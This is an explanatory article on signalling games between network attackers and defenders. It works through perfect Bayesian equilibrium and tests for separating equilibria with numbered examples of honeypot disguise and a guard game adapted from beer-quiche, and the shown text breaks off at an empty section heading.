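# Signalling games between an attacker and a defender: finding and checking separating and pooling equilibria

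## What a signalling game is and what counts as an equilibrium

A signalling game is a model from game theory in which one player knows something that a second player does not, and the informed player acts first. The second player sees the act, infers what it can, and responds. Economists developed the theory to study job applicants and sellers of used cars, biologists apply it to deer antlers, and computer security researchers have used it since at least 2009 to study contests between network attackers and defenders. A typical case is the honeypot, a decoy computer that a defender sets up to lure intruders. The defender knows which machines are decoys, but an intruder sees only how each machine appears and has to decide whether to break in.

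### The order of play

The informed player is called the sender and the other player the receiver. The game starts with a chance move that sets the sender's type. Both players know the probability of each type, and these probabilities are called the prior. The sender learns its type and picks a message. The receiver sees the message but not the type and picks a reply, which ends the game. Each player's payoff may depend on the type, the message and the reply. In the honeypot case, the type is "real" or "decoy", the prior is the share of decoys on the network, the message might be the software version that a machine displays, and the reply is to attack or to leave.

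Either the attacker or the defender can be the sender, but the informed side must move first. For example, the sender could be an intruder who knows their own skill and whose first probe the defender can observe, or a defender with decoys. If the uninformed side moves first, such as by offering a menu of terms for the other side to choose from, economists call this screening, and Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, treat it as a different game.

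A message can be something other than a statement. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) starts with a doctor's framed degree, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a phone message from an old friend. A doctor who misrepresents a degree faces heavy penalties, an endorsement costs the manufacturer money, and a misleading phone message costs almost nothing. A message is costless if it does not itself change anyone's payoff, and the literature calls this cheap talk. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) reserves the term "signalling game" for messages that do affect payoffs, while Sobel counts cheap talk as a special case. The wider usage suits security better, since displaying a false version number may cost a defender nothing, and the equilibrium conditions are the same either way.

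A strategy is a complete plan. The sender's plan specifies a message for every type, including the types that chance did not pick, because the receiver has to reason about what those types would have done. The receiver's plan specifies a reply to every message, including messages that nobody sends. Either plan may involve probabilities, such as attacking with probability 0.6. With two types, two messages and two replies, each player has four plans without probabilities, which makes sixteen pairs to check. Both types send the same message in two of the sender's plans and different messages in the other two.

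### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

After a message the receiver holds a belief, meaning a probability for each type given that message. Where possible, Bayes' rule supplies it. Take a network of 100 machines, 80 real and 20 decoys, and suppose that a quarter of the real ones and three quarters of the decoys display an old software version. An intruder who sees the old version is looking at one of 20 real machines or one of 15 decoys, so the probability of a decoy is

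$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.20}{0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.15}{0.35} \approx 0.43.$$

Seeing the old version raises the probability of a decoy from 0.20 to 0.43. Seeing the new version lowers it to 5/65, or about 0.08, because 60 real machines and 5 decoys display that version. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how often each message appears (35 and 65 times in 100), equals the prior of 0.20. This is always true of correctly calculated beliefs, so it is a quick way to check the arithmetic.

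Suppose the intruder gets 2 for breaking into a real machine, −3 for walking into a decoy and 0 for leaving. After seeing the old version, the intruder expects a payoff of about −0.14 from attacking, and so leaves. After seeing the new version, the intruder expects about 1.6, and so attacks.

But then the defender has no reason to stick to those display rates. The old version keeps intruders away, so if the display is free to change, the defender should show the old version on every real machine. If the decoys carry on as before, 80 real machines and 15 decoys then show it. The probability that a machine showing the old version is a decoy drops to 0.16, so attacking is worthwhile again and the old version no longer protects anything. *Signaling Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2025) describes three unknowns (the sender's strategy, the receiver's strategy and the beliefs), with each equilibrium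 condition linking two of them. The usual way to solve such a game is therefore to guess one of the three and check whether the other two lead back to it.

### The conditions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Here $t$ is a type, $m$ is a message and $a$ is a reply. The prior is $p(t)$, and the payoffs are $u(t,m,a)$ for the sender and $v(t,m,a)$ for the receiver. Type $t$ sends $m$ with probability $\sigma(m \mid t)$, and the receiver answers $m$ with $a$ with probability $\rho(a \mid m)$. After seeing $m$, the receiver believes the sender is type $t$ with probability $\mu(t \mid m)$. A message is on-path if some type sends it with positive probability, and off-path otherwise. The strategies and beliefs $(\sigma, \rho, \mu)$ form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if they meet four conditions.

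1. Each type's message is best for it. If $\sigma(m \mid t) > 0$, then $m$ maximises $\sum_a \rho(a \mid m')\,u(t,m',a)$ over all messages $m'$.
2. The reply to every message, on-path or off-path, is best given the belief after that message. If $\rho(a \mid m) > 0$, then $a$ maximises $\sum_t \mu(t \mid m)\,v(t,m,a')$ over all replies $a'$.
3. Beliefs after on-path messages follow Bayes' rule:

$$\mu(t \mid m) = \frac{\sigma(m \mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} \sigma(m \mid t')\,p(t')} \quad \text{whenever the denominator is positive.}$$

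4. Beliefs after off-path messages are free. Any probabilities that sum to one will do.

Condition 1 must hold for every type, so a proposed equilibrium fails if even one type would gain by sending a different message. The condition also applies to every message that a type sends with positive probability, so a type that mixes between two messages must be indifferent between them. Likewise, condition 2 requires a receiver who mixes between replies to be indifferent between them.

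Condition 4 is needed because the formula in condition 3 gives zero divided by zero for a message that nobody sends. Statisticians can usually assume this case away, as Battigalli notes, but in a signalling game the denominator depends on the sender's choices, and the sender may never send some messages. The receiver still needs a belief after such a message, because condition 2 applies to every message.

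Condition 2 also imposes a less obvious restriction by attaching one belief, and so one reply (possibly mixed), to each message. In equilibrium, a single reply must therefore deter every type from sending a given off-path message. Wolitzky points out that this amounts to assuming that a deviating sender knows what the receiver would believe. This assumption is part of the standard definition, but it need not hold if equilibrium is meant to be the resting point of a learning process.

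### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. In a signalling game, this means that conditions 1 and 3 hold, but condition 2 need hold only for on-path messages. Replies to messages that nobody sends are therefore not checked, and a small example shows the problem this causes.

An intruder is skilled or unskilled with equal probability and knows which. The intruder either probes a network or stays away. After a probe, the defender either blocks that one connection or shuts the whole network down. If the intruder stays away, both players get 0. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows, with the intruder's first.

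| | Defender blocks | Defender shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled intruder probes | 2, −3 | −5, −10 |
| Unskilled intruder probes | −1, −1 | −5, −10 |

Suppose that both types stay away and that the defender plans to shut everything down after any probe. This is a Nash equilibrium. Neither type gains by probing, which would change its payoff from 0 to −5, and the defender cannot gain by changing the plan because no probe ever comes. But the threat is empty, because if a probe did arrive, the defender would lose 10 by shutting down and only between 1 and 3 by blocking, depending on how likely the intruder was to be skilled. No belief makes the shutdown a best reply, so condition 2 rules it out. In the game's only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the defender blocks, the skilled type probes and the unskilled type stays away. An automatic shutdown that nobody could override would make this a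 different game, since the defender would in effect have moved first. Kreps and Sobel give the extreme version of an empty threat, in which the receiver threatens to "blow up the world" after an unused message, and Nash equilibrium allows it.

Subgame perfection removes empty threats from games where everyone sees everything, but it cannot do so here. It tests each part of a game that can stand alone, and the rest of the game after a probe does not stand alone because the defender does not know which type sent it. Manea makes the general point in *14.126 Game Theory* that when types are private, the only subgame is the whole game until someone specifies beliefs.

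Condition 2 rules out a threat only if no belief could justify it. It still allows a harsh reply that is best under some belief, however odd, and this causes problems with pooling equilibria.

### Separating, pooling and semi-separating equilibria

In a separating equilibrium each type sends a different message, so the receiver's belief after each on-path message puts probability 1 on a single type. The equilibrium with the skilled and unskilled intruders is separating. In a pooling equilibrium all types send the same message, so the receiver's belief after that message equals the prior, and every other message is off-path.

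In a semi-separating equilibrium, at least one type mixes between messages, and the receiver learns something about the sender's type but not everything. The 35 machines with an old version number gave the intruder this kind of partial information, although the display rates in that example were not an equilibrium. Wolitzky uses the term more broadly, for any equilibrium that is neither pooling nor separating. For example, two of three types might share a message while the third sends its own, with no type mixing. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two types.

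These labels describe equilibria, and a single game can have more than one kind. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard example. Suppose half of all job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2. Schooling doesn't affect productivity, but a unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. The employer sees an applicant's schooling but not their productivity, and pays what it expects the applicant to be worth.

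Suppose first that the employer takes 1.5 units of schooling or more as proof of high productivity and anything less as proof of low productivity. A high-productivity applicant gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with the schooling and 1 without it, so she chooses the schooling. A low-productivity applicant gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with it and 1 without it, so he does not. The employer's beliefs are correct and the two types choose differently, so this is a separating equilibrium. Any threshold between 1 and 2 also works, so there are infinitely many separating equilibria.

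Suppose instead that the employer thinks an applicant with less than 1.5 units could be from either group, and pays such applicants the average, 1.5. Schooling would leave even the productive group with only 1.25, so nobody goes to school. The employer's belief about unschooled applicants is again correct, and the equilibrium is pooling. Both groups do better than in the separating equilibrium, where they get 1 and 1.25. The payoff functions and the prior are the same in both cases. The equilibria differ because the employer holds different beliefs about unschooled applicants, and applicants respond to each belief in a way that confirms it.

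Separation in Spence's job market requires schooling to cost the more productive group less. If a unit of schooling cost both groups the same, they would face identical choices, and employers could not use schooling to tell them apart.

### Where the theory came from

The idea of a type comes from Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. If neither player knows the other's payoffs, the first player's choice depends on a guess about the second player's payoffs, on a guess about the second player's guess, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by starting the game with a lottery over the unknown facts. Everybody knows the odds, but each player sees only part of the result. A signalling game is a very simple case, in which the sender sees the result and the receiver does not. Both players must start from the same odds, which is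 a substantial assumption when one of them is an intruder and the other owns the network. Harsanyi took up mismatched odds separately.

Spence's job market model came six years later, and Spence already solved it by guessing a set of beliefs and checking that the resulting behaviour matches them. But this early work on markets did not use formal game theory, and Kreps and Sobel recall that different papers reached contradictory answers. When theorists wrote the models out as explicit games in the 1980s, they found that much of the conflict came from unstated differences in the rules. The solution concept also took time to settle. Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium in 1982, and Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave a precise version of the closely related perfect Bayesian equilibrium for one class of games. The game theorist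 Milchtaich still calls the general notion "somewhat nebulous". For signalling games, however, the four conditions above are the standard definition, and they give exactly the sequential equilibria when there are finitely many types, messages and replies.

Carroll and Grosu (2009) presented an early network security model in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*. The defender can disguise a normal system as a honeypot or a honeypot as a normal system, and the solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. *Deception by Design* (2015) added an attacker who can detect deception. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) find three equilibrium regimes in a honeypot game. The prior, which is the share of honeypots on the network, determines which regime applies.

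## Writing an attacker and a defender into the model

Security models, like the early market models, can contradict one another when modellers don't state their assumptions. Before solving the game, a modeller has to specify who the sender is, which messages each type can send, what each message costs each type, and which reply each type wants. The last of these has the largest effect on which equilibria exist.

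### Who is the sender?

A defender with decoys is naturally modelled as the sender, because the defender chooses how every machine looks before any intruder arrives. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) builds on a distinction from military studies between "hiding the real" and "showing the false". A defender hides the real by making a working server look like a decoy, and shows the false by making a decoy look like a working server.

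Many security models are Stackelberg games, in which a leader (usually the defender) moves first and a follower sees the move and replies. These are simpler than signalling games, and they are enough when the defender has no relevant private information.

Pawlick and colleagues use a definition of deception that covers both causing a false belief and preventing a true one. In equilibrium, a disguise can stop the intruder from learning which machines are decoys, but it cannot make the intruder underestimate how many there are, because equilibrium beliefs average out to the prior. Studying intruders who have never heard of decoys requires a different model.

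The attacker can also be the sender. In *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, Huang and Zhu (2018) consider a user who is either legitimate or an attacker posing as legitimate. The user may ask for higher access privileges, and the defender permits or restricts the request. If the user asks for nothing, both sides get 0. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows, with the user's payoff listed first and all the $r$ terms positive.

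| | Defender permits | Defender restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user asks | $r_1$, $r_1$ | $-r_1$, $-r_1$ |
| Attacker asks | $r_2$, $-r_2$ | $-r_0$, $r_0$ |

Huang and Zhu first use these payoffs in a game with simultaneous moves, and then introduce the signalling version, in which the user moves first. After a request, the defender should permit it if the probability that the user is legitimate is at least

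$$\frac{r_0 + r_2}{r_0 + r_2 + 2r_1}.$$

This is the defender's break-even belief, at which the two replies are equally good. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are 1 and an attacker with privileges does 10 units of damage, the break-even belief is 11/13, so the defender should be about 85% sure before saying yes. Models of link-flooding attacks, in which the attacker clogs a network connection with ordinary-looking traffic, also make the attacker the sender.

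In practice, both sides usually have private information. The intruder doesn't know which files are bait, and the defender doesn't know which users are intruders. Huang and Zhu go on to a model with private information on both sides and several rounds of play, but that is no longer a signalling game. To keep the model a signalling game, the modeller has to pick the hidden fact that matters most for the question. The defender should be the sender if the question is how to disguise decoys, and the attacker should be the sender if it is how strictly to treat unusual requests.

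Xu and colleagues also simplify the problem by treating each machine as its own defender and having the attacker decide about each one separately. A network of 100 machines is then 100 copies of one small game. This is reasonable if the attacker can attack as many machines as they like, but less so if they have time for only one attack. They would then compare machines and pick the most promising, which a separate choice between "attack" and "leave" for each machine cannot represent.

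### What does a message cost?

In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu assume that a message, such as a displayed version number, doesn't affect payoffs, which depend only on the type and the reply. Such messages have no built-in meaning. If the defender can label any machine "real" or "decoy" without changing the payoffs, then swapping the two labels throughout an equilibrium gives another equilibrium.

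Other disguises place a greater burden on the defender. *Thwarting Cyber-Attack Reconnaissance* lists several ways to put off an attacker, including deliberate delays, error messages and making the system look like a honeypot. These do little harm on a decoy because nobody uses it for work, but on a working server legitimate users would face the delays and errors too. Hiding the real is therefore plausibly more of a burden than showing the false, although the gap will depend on the disguise.

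A costly disguise is pointless if attackers don't notice it. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, which studies real machines disguised as decoys, reports experiments in which people picked up fairly subtle clues to deception in otherwise normal text. This suggests that attackers would not find it hard to spot the signs of a honeypot. The paper also describes a "second-order" effect, in which attackers who think they have seen through one deception are less alert to the next. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium cannot represent this effect, because its receiver draws the correct inference from every on-path message.

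A message can also change what an attack is worth. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the message is how active a machine looks. An attack on a honeypot earns the defender $\alpha$ if the honeypot looks quiet and $f\alpha$ if it looks busy. An attack on a normal machine costs the defender $g\alpha$ if the machine looks quiet and $hg\alpha$ if it looks busy. Both $f$ and $h$ are greater than 1. The attacker's gains and losses mirror these, less a cost $c_a$ for any attack. Only a honeypot pays directly for looking busy. Setting the attacker's expected payoff to zero gives a separate break-even belief for each message:

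$$\text{quiet: } \frac{g\alpha - c_a}{(g+1)\alpha}, \qquad \text{busy: } \frac{hg\alpha - c_a}{(hg+f)\alpha}.$$

The belief here is the probability that the machine is a honeypot, and the attacker attacks when this probability is below the threshold. With $\alpha = 1$, $g = 3$, $h = 2$, $f = 2$ and $c_a = 1$, the thresholds are 0.5 for a quiet machine and 0.625 for a busy one. An attacker who is 55% sure of facing a honeypot should therefore leave a quiet machine alone but attack a busy one. Using the same threshold for both messages in a model like this gives wrong answers.

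### Can every type send every message?

In the basic model, all types can send the same messages, but Kreps and Sobel note that the available messages could depend on the type. In the extreme case, which Sobel defines separately, each type has a message that only it can send. For example, suppose every legitimate user carries a hardware token that an intruder cannot copy. If legitimate users benefit from showing the token, they all show it, and the defender can conclude that anyone who doesn't show one is an intruder.

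Decoys may also be unable to send some messages. A low-interaction honeypot is a simple device built mainly to detect attacks, while a high-interaction one emulates a full system. The simple device may be able to display a convincing version number but not to keep looking like a busy server. The modeller can write this limit into the payoffs by giving a type that sends an impossible message a penalty larger than any gain it could receive.

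Sometimes a type can send several messages but doesn't choose between them. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a normal machine's workload determines how active it looks, and only the honeypots choose. Condition 1 of the equilibrium definition, that each type's message is best for it, then applies only to the honeypots. Assuming that normal machines don't choose is sensible if the operator can't slow down a power station's control system to confuse intruders, but it would be a poor assumption if the message were a version number, which the operator can change on any machine.

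### Do the types want the same reply?

An attacker wants to attack real machines and avoid decoys. The defender wants the reverse, since an attack on a decoy gives the defender information and an attack on a real machine does damage. The defender therefore does worse if the attacker knows a machine's type, whether it is real or a decoy.

In Huang and Zhu's model, by comparison, legitimate users and attackers both want the defender to permit the request, but the defender wants to permit it only for legitimate users. A legitimate user therefore gains if the defender knows which type of user is making the request, and only the attacker has a reason to pretend to be the other type.

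The conflict in the decoy case arises because the types want opposite replies and the attacker wants to give each type the reply it doesn't want. Opposite wishes alone would not cause a conflict. For example, one patient may need surgery and another rest, but both can honestly describe their symptoms because the doctor wants to give each the right treatment.

This affects what a separating equilibrium requires. Suppose one display reliably marked real machines and another decoys. The defender would want to switch the display on a real machine to avoid an attack, and on a decoy to attract one. Some cost would have to discourage both switches. Among Huang and Zhu's users, only the attacker wants to switch, so there is only one switch to discourage.

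Whether both types want the same reply also affects threats. If they do, the receiver can discourage an unexpected message by answering it with the reply that both dislike. This doesn't work with decoys, because an attacker who attacks any machine with an unexpected display discourages that display on real machines but encourages it on decoys.

Much of the general theory covers only games in which every type of sender ranks the receiver's replies in the same order. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, states this condition as $u(t,m,a') > u(t,m,a)$ for every type $t$ and message $m$ whenever reply $a'$ is higher than reply $a$. Spence's job applicants satisfy it because they all prefer higher wages, but a defender with decoys does not, so results about job-market signalling don't automatically carry over to honeypots.

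### Carroll and Grosu's model and the decoy game

In Carroll and Grosu's model, the defender can disguise normal machines as honeypots and honeypots as normal machines. They work out which strategies can form perfect Bayesian equilibria and discuss what the defender gains from the deceptive ones. They presented the work in 2009 and published the journal article in 2011.

Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* adapts its model and parameters from this work. In their version, the ratio of honeypots to normal systems is fixed. The attacker loses $c_a$ on any attack, gains $v_a$ by compromising a normal system and loses a further $c_o$ by attacking a honeypot. The defender gains $v_g$ when a normal system is not attacked, loses $c_c$ when an attacker compromises one, and gains $v_o$ by observing an attack on a honeypot.

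Carroll and Grosu's attacker can attack, withdraw, or test the system first and use the result to decide whether to attack. Pawlick and Zhu leave out the test because they model detection as evidence that may appear by chance after the defender's message. Leaving it out can change the attacker's best choice. For example, an attacker might gain 15 from a real machine and lose 22 on a decoy, on a network where 20% of the machines are decoys and appearances reveal nothing. The expected payoff from attacking blindly is $0.8 \times 15 - 0.2 \times 22 = 7.6$. A perfect test would let the attacker avoid the decoys and raise the expected payoff to 12 before the cost of the test, so the attacker should test first if the test costs less than 4.4. A model without the test is therefore reasonable only if testing is expensive or unreliable.

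The decoy game uses the sample numbers from *Deception by Design*. An attacker gets 15 for attacking a real machine, −22 for attacking a decoy and 0 for leaving. With a real machine, the defender gets −10 if the attacker attacks and 1 if the attacker leaves. With a decoy, the defender gets 5 if the attacker attacks and 0 if the attacker leaves.

This example adds two illustrative disguise costs, which are not based on measurements, to the published numbers. Disguising a real machine as a decoy lowers the defender's payoff by 5.5, and disguising a decoy as a real machine lowers it by 1. An honest display doesn't change the payoff. The resulting payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first.

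| Machine and display | Attacker attacks | Attacker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine, looks real | −10, 15 | 1, 0 |
| Real machine, looks like a decoy | −15.5, 15 | −4.5, 0 |
| Decoy, looks like a decoy | 5, −22 | 0, 0 |
| Decoy, looks real | 4, −22 | −1, 0 |

The display doesn't affect the attacker's payoffs, so the break-even belief is the same for every display. If the attacker believes a machine is a decoy with probability $\mu$, attacking is worth $15(1-\mu) - 22\mu = 15 - 37\mu$. The attacker attacks if $\mu$ is below 15/37, or about 0.405, and leaves if it is above. The prior share of decoys, $d$, can take any value between 0 and 1.

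The defender gains $1 - (-10) = 11$ if the attacker withdraws from a real machine instead of attacking it. Disguising the machine costs 5.5, so it benefits the defender only if it lowers the probability of attack by more than 0.5. An attack on a decoy is worth 5 to the defender, and making the decoy look real costs 1, so this disguise is worthwhile if it raises the probability of attack by more than 0.2. If the first cost were above 11, or the second above 5, that disguise could never benefit the defender, whatever the attacker did. Setting both costs to zero gives the version in *Deception by Design*.

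### The guard game

The guard game adapts an example that Cho and Kreps published in 1987, usually called the beer-quiche game. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (Bearman, 2023) presents it with players called Anne and Bob. Bob wants to duel Anne only if she is weak. Anne is strong with probability 0.9, and Bob sees only what she has for breakfast. Anne gets 1 for having her favourite breakfast, which is beer if she is strong and quiche if she is weak, and 2 more if Bob doesn't challenge her. Bob gets 1 for challenging a weak Anne or not challenging a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

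In the security version, Anne is a defender whose network is strong or weak, and Bob is an attacker who wants to hit only weak networks. The defender either shows its defences, for example by making its monitoring visible, or hides them. A strong defender gets 1 for showing them, and a weak one gets $k$ for hiding them. Either type gets 2 more if the attacker leaves. The table again gives the defender's payoff first.

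| Defender and message | Attacker attacks | Attacker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, shows guard | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, hides guard | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak, shows guard | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, hides guard | $k$, 1 | $k+2$, 0 |

When $k = 1$ and the defender is weak with probability 0.1, the payoffs and prior are the same as in the original game. Varying $k$ changes how hard it is for a weak defender to look strong.

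The attacker earns 1 for leaving a strong network and the defender earns a bonus for showing its guard, but only the differences between a player's payoffs affect its choices. The attacker would choose the same way if it got 0 for leaving, 1 for attacking a weak network and −1 for attacking a strong one. Similarly, subtracting 1 from all the strong type's payoffs and $k$ from all the weak type's leaves their choices unchanged. After that subtraction, an honest display neither raises nor lowers the defender's payoff, as in the decoy game. Hiding lowers a strong defender's payoff by 1, and a show of strength lowers a weak defender's by $k$.

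The attacker attacks if the probability that the defender is weak is above one half. The prior probability is 0.1. With no further information, leaving has an expected payoff of 0.9 and attacking has 0.1, so the attacker leaves.

Both types of defender want the attacker to leave. A strong defender wants the attacker to know it is strong, and a weak one wants to pass as strong, like Huang and Zhu's legitimate users and attackers respectively. This agreement about replies doesn't make the guard game "monotone" in Zeng's full sense, which also requires that the same message reduce every type's payoff the least.

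Because escaping an attack is worth 2, a weak defender gains from showing a guard only if this lowers the probability of attack by more than $k/2$, which is 0.5 when $k = 1$. When $k$ is above 2, a weak defender cannot gain from showing a guard, however the attacker responds.

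## Testing for a separating equilibrium

Separating equilibria are the easiest kind to look for, because each message reveals its sender's type and the receiver's beliefs need no calculation.

### The procedure

The steps below follow a teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finding PBE in Signaling Games*, for a game with two types and two messages.

1. Assign a different message to each type.
2. After each message, set the receiver's belief to certainty that the assigned type sent it.
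3. Find the receiver's best reply to each message, given that belief.
4. For each type, compare the payoff from its own message with the payoff from the other type's message. If either type would gain by switching, discard the assignment.
5. Reverse the assignment and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because a type that switches messages also gets a different reply. The receiver bases its reply on the message, so it treats an imitator exactly as it would treat the type being imitated. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, suggests asking whether a type would still choose its own message if it could completely fool its opponent into thinking it was the other type.

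Suppose type $t_1$ sends $m_1$ and type $t_2$ sends $m_2$. Let $a_1$ be the receiver's best reply to $m_1$ when it is sure of facing $t_1$, and $a_2$ its best reply to $m_2$ when it is sure of facing $t_2$. The assignment is an equilibrium if

$$u(t_1,m_1,a_1) \ge u(t_1,m_2,a_2) \quad\text{and}\quad u(t_2,m_2,a_2) \ge u(t_2,m_1,a_1).$$

The prior does not appear in either inequality, so the test is the same for a network with 1% decoys as for one with 90%. If the receiver has two equally good replies to a known type, the test has to be run for each reply and for mixtures of the two.

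In the handout's example, one type gets 2 from the message L whatever the reply, and at least 3 from the message R, so it always sends R. That immediately rules out the separating assignment in which it sends L. In the other assignment, the second type sends L and gets 2. If it switched to R, the receiver would take it for the first type, and the reply would give it a payoff of $x$. With $x = 2$ the second type gains nothing by switching, so the equilibrium exists, since a type only has to be no worse off with its own message. With $x = 4$ the second type would switch, so the game has no separating equilibrium.

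Often the payoff splits into a part that depends on the reply and a part that depends on the message, so that $u(t,m,a) = w(t,a) - c(t,m)$. The inequality for $t_1$ then becomes

$$c(t_1,m_2) - c(t_1,m_1) \ \ge\ w(t_1,a_2) - w(t_1,a_1).$$

The left side is the extra cost to $t_1$ of sending the other type's message. The right side is what the receiver's reply to that message is worth to $t_1$. Separation requires that, for each type, the cost of imitating the other is at least as large as the benefit. The decoy game and the guard game both have payoffs of this form.

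### Honest and reversed labels in the decoy game

The first candidate is honest labelling, in which real machines look real and decoys look like decoys. The attacker is then sure what each machine is, so it attacks every machine that looks real and leaves alone those that look like decoys.

Under honest labelling, the attacker attacks a real machine and the defender gets −10. If the defender disguised the machine as a decoy at a cost of $c_R$, the attacker would leave it alone and the defender would get $1 - c_R$. The defender keeps the honest label only if $-10 \ge 1 - c_R$, so $c_R$ must be at least 11.

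A defender with a decoy gets 0 under honest labelling. If the defender made the decoy look real at a cost of $c_D$, the attacker would attack it and the defender would get $5 - c_D$. Honest labelling can be an equilibrium only if $c_D$ is at least 5.

In the decoy game these costs are 5.5 and 1, and both are too low. Disguising a real machine raises its payoff from −10 to −4.5, and disguising a decoy raises its payoff from 0 to 4. Either gain alone would break the separating equilibrium. For example, if disguising a real machine cost 12 but disguising a decoy still cost 1, real machines would keep their honest labels and decoys would copy them, so the attacker could no longer be sure that a machine that looks real is real.

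In the reverse case, real machines look like decoys and decoys look real. The attacker infers this, so it attacks whatever looks like a decoy and leaves whatever looks real alone. After subtracting the penalty for disguise, the defender's payoff is −15.5 for a real machine, which is attacked, and −1 for a decoy, which is ignored. If the defender dropped the disguise, the payoffs would be 1 and 5 respectively.

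Reversed labels cannot be an equilibrium however high the disguise costs are, because both types already incur those costs and would avoid them by switching to honest labels. The gain from switching is $11 + c_R$ for a real machine and $5 + c_D$ for a decoy, which is positive for any costs of zero or more. Honest labelling is therefore the only possible separating equilibrium in this game, and it exists only when $c_R \ge 11$ and $c_D \ge 5$. Even then, the defender gains little from its decoys because the attacker avoids all of them.

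### Why costless messages cannot separate opposed players

When disguise does not reduce the sender's payoff, the thresholds of 11 and 5 cannot be met. *Deception by Design* states in Theorem 2 that no separating equilibrium exists in its honeypot game, and explains this by the players' opposing preferences. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, state the result more generally as Lemma 1, for any game with two types, two messages and two replies that meets five assumptions. One assumption is that messages do not affect payoffs. Under two more, the receiver does better by matching its reply to the type, and under the last two, each type of sender does better if the receiver fails to match. They omit the proof as straightforward, and it is short.

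Suppose a separating equilibrium exists. After $m_1$ the receiver is certain that the type is $t_1$ and chooses the matching reply $a_1$, and after $m_2$ it chooses $a_2$. Type $t_1$ therefore gets $w(t_1,a_1)$. If it sent $m_2$ instead, it would get $w(t_1,a_2)$, since the message itself does not affect payoffs. By assumption $t_1$ prefers the reply that does not match, so $w(t_1,a_2) > w(t_1,a_1)$ and $t_1$ gains by switching, which contradicts equilibrium.

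The argument doesn't depend on the prior or on what the messages appear to mean, so it rules out both honest and reversed labels. Adding more messages doesn't help, since the deviation uses only a message that the other type already sends. The argument does require the receiver to treat the two types differently. If the cost of an attack were so high that the attacker would leave alone even a machine it knew to be real, free labels could be honest, because they wouldn't affect the attacker's choice.

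Lemma 1 is also meant to cover the 2018 model, which adds a detector that may raise an alarm when a message is false. The lemma holds for every detector that sometimes errs, but a detector that never errs is another exception. The attacker then learns the type whatever the display shows, so a false display gains the defender nothing and honest labelling is an equilibrium. Theorem 5 of *Deception by Design* covers this case and allows the defender any labelling.

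According to the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, the honeypot model of Carroll and Grosu has no separating equilibrium for the same reason: disguise is costless, and the defender never wants to reveal what a system is.

Besides opposed interests, free messages can fail to separate types because both types want the same reply and so send whichever message produces it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model a defender who tries to deter cyberattacks by making costless and unverifiable claims about its ability to retaliate. They find no separating equilibrium in which the defender always signals its true capability. A version of the guard game in which neither type cares about the display illustrates the problem. If the attacker left alone everyone who showed a guard and attacked everyone else, a weak defender could gain 2 by showing one and would lose nothing.

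Free messages can separate types when each type likes the reply meant for it at least as much as the reply meant for the other, as with the patients who want the treatment they need. Attackers and defenders seldom have such compatible interests, so separation between them usually depends on message costs. The 2018 paper describes the economist Navin Kartik's model, in which the cost of lying is a parameter. When that cost is zero, the model is cheap talk, and when it is infinite, the sender can keep silent but cannot lie. In the decoy game, honest labelling requires a lying cost of at least 11 for a real machine and at least 5 for a decoy.

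### How much a show of strength must cost

In the guard game, the natural assignment has strong defenders show their guard and weak ones hide it. The attacker then leaves anyone who shows a guard and attacks anyone who hides. A strong defender gets 3 by showing its guard and would get 0 by hiding, since it would be attacked, so it has no reason to switch. A weak defender gets $k$ by hiding. If it showed a guard, the attacker would take it for a strong defender and leave, so it would get 2. The assignment is an equilibrium if $k$ is at least 2.

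With $k = 1$, as in the original beer-quiche game, a weak defender gains 1 by imitating a strong one, so separation fails. The reversed assignment, with strong defenders hiding and weak ones showing, fails for every $k$. The attacker would attack anyone who showed a guard, so a weak defender would get 0 by showing one and $k + 2$ by hiding. Checking only the strong type would miss this problem, because strong defenders would get 2 by hiding and only 1 by showing a guard and being attacked.

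This is the general condition again, with $k$ as the cost of imitation and 2 as what imitation is worth.

Separation also requires that the message not lower the genuine type's payoff too much. This limit doesn't matter in the guard game, because a strong defender prefers to show its guard. Suppose instead that visible monitoring lowers a strong defender's payoff by $g$. It then gets $2 - g$ by showing its guard and 0 by hiding it and suffering an attack, so it will show its guard only if $g \le 2$. Separation now requires $g \le 2 \le k$. The same two conditions give the range of 1 to 2 units of schooling in Spence's job market, because schooling must cost the less productive applicants at least the extra wage of 1 and the productive ones no more than that.

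Like schooling, a security measure is a poor signal if it costs both types the same, however expensive it is. It can separate the types only if it is harder for a weak defender to fake than for a strong defender to provide.

The cost also has to penalise lying. In a model by Mohammadi and colleagues, described in the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, a fake account on a social network watches how other users behave and decides whether to report them as compromised. Reporting is costly, but the cost doesn't depend on who the user really is, and it doesn't penalise lying. The model has no separating equilibrium.

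### Published models in which signals are costly

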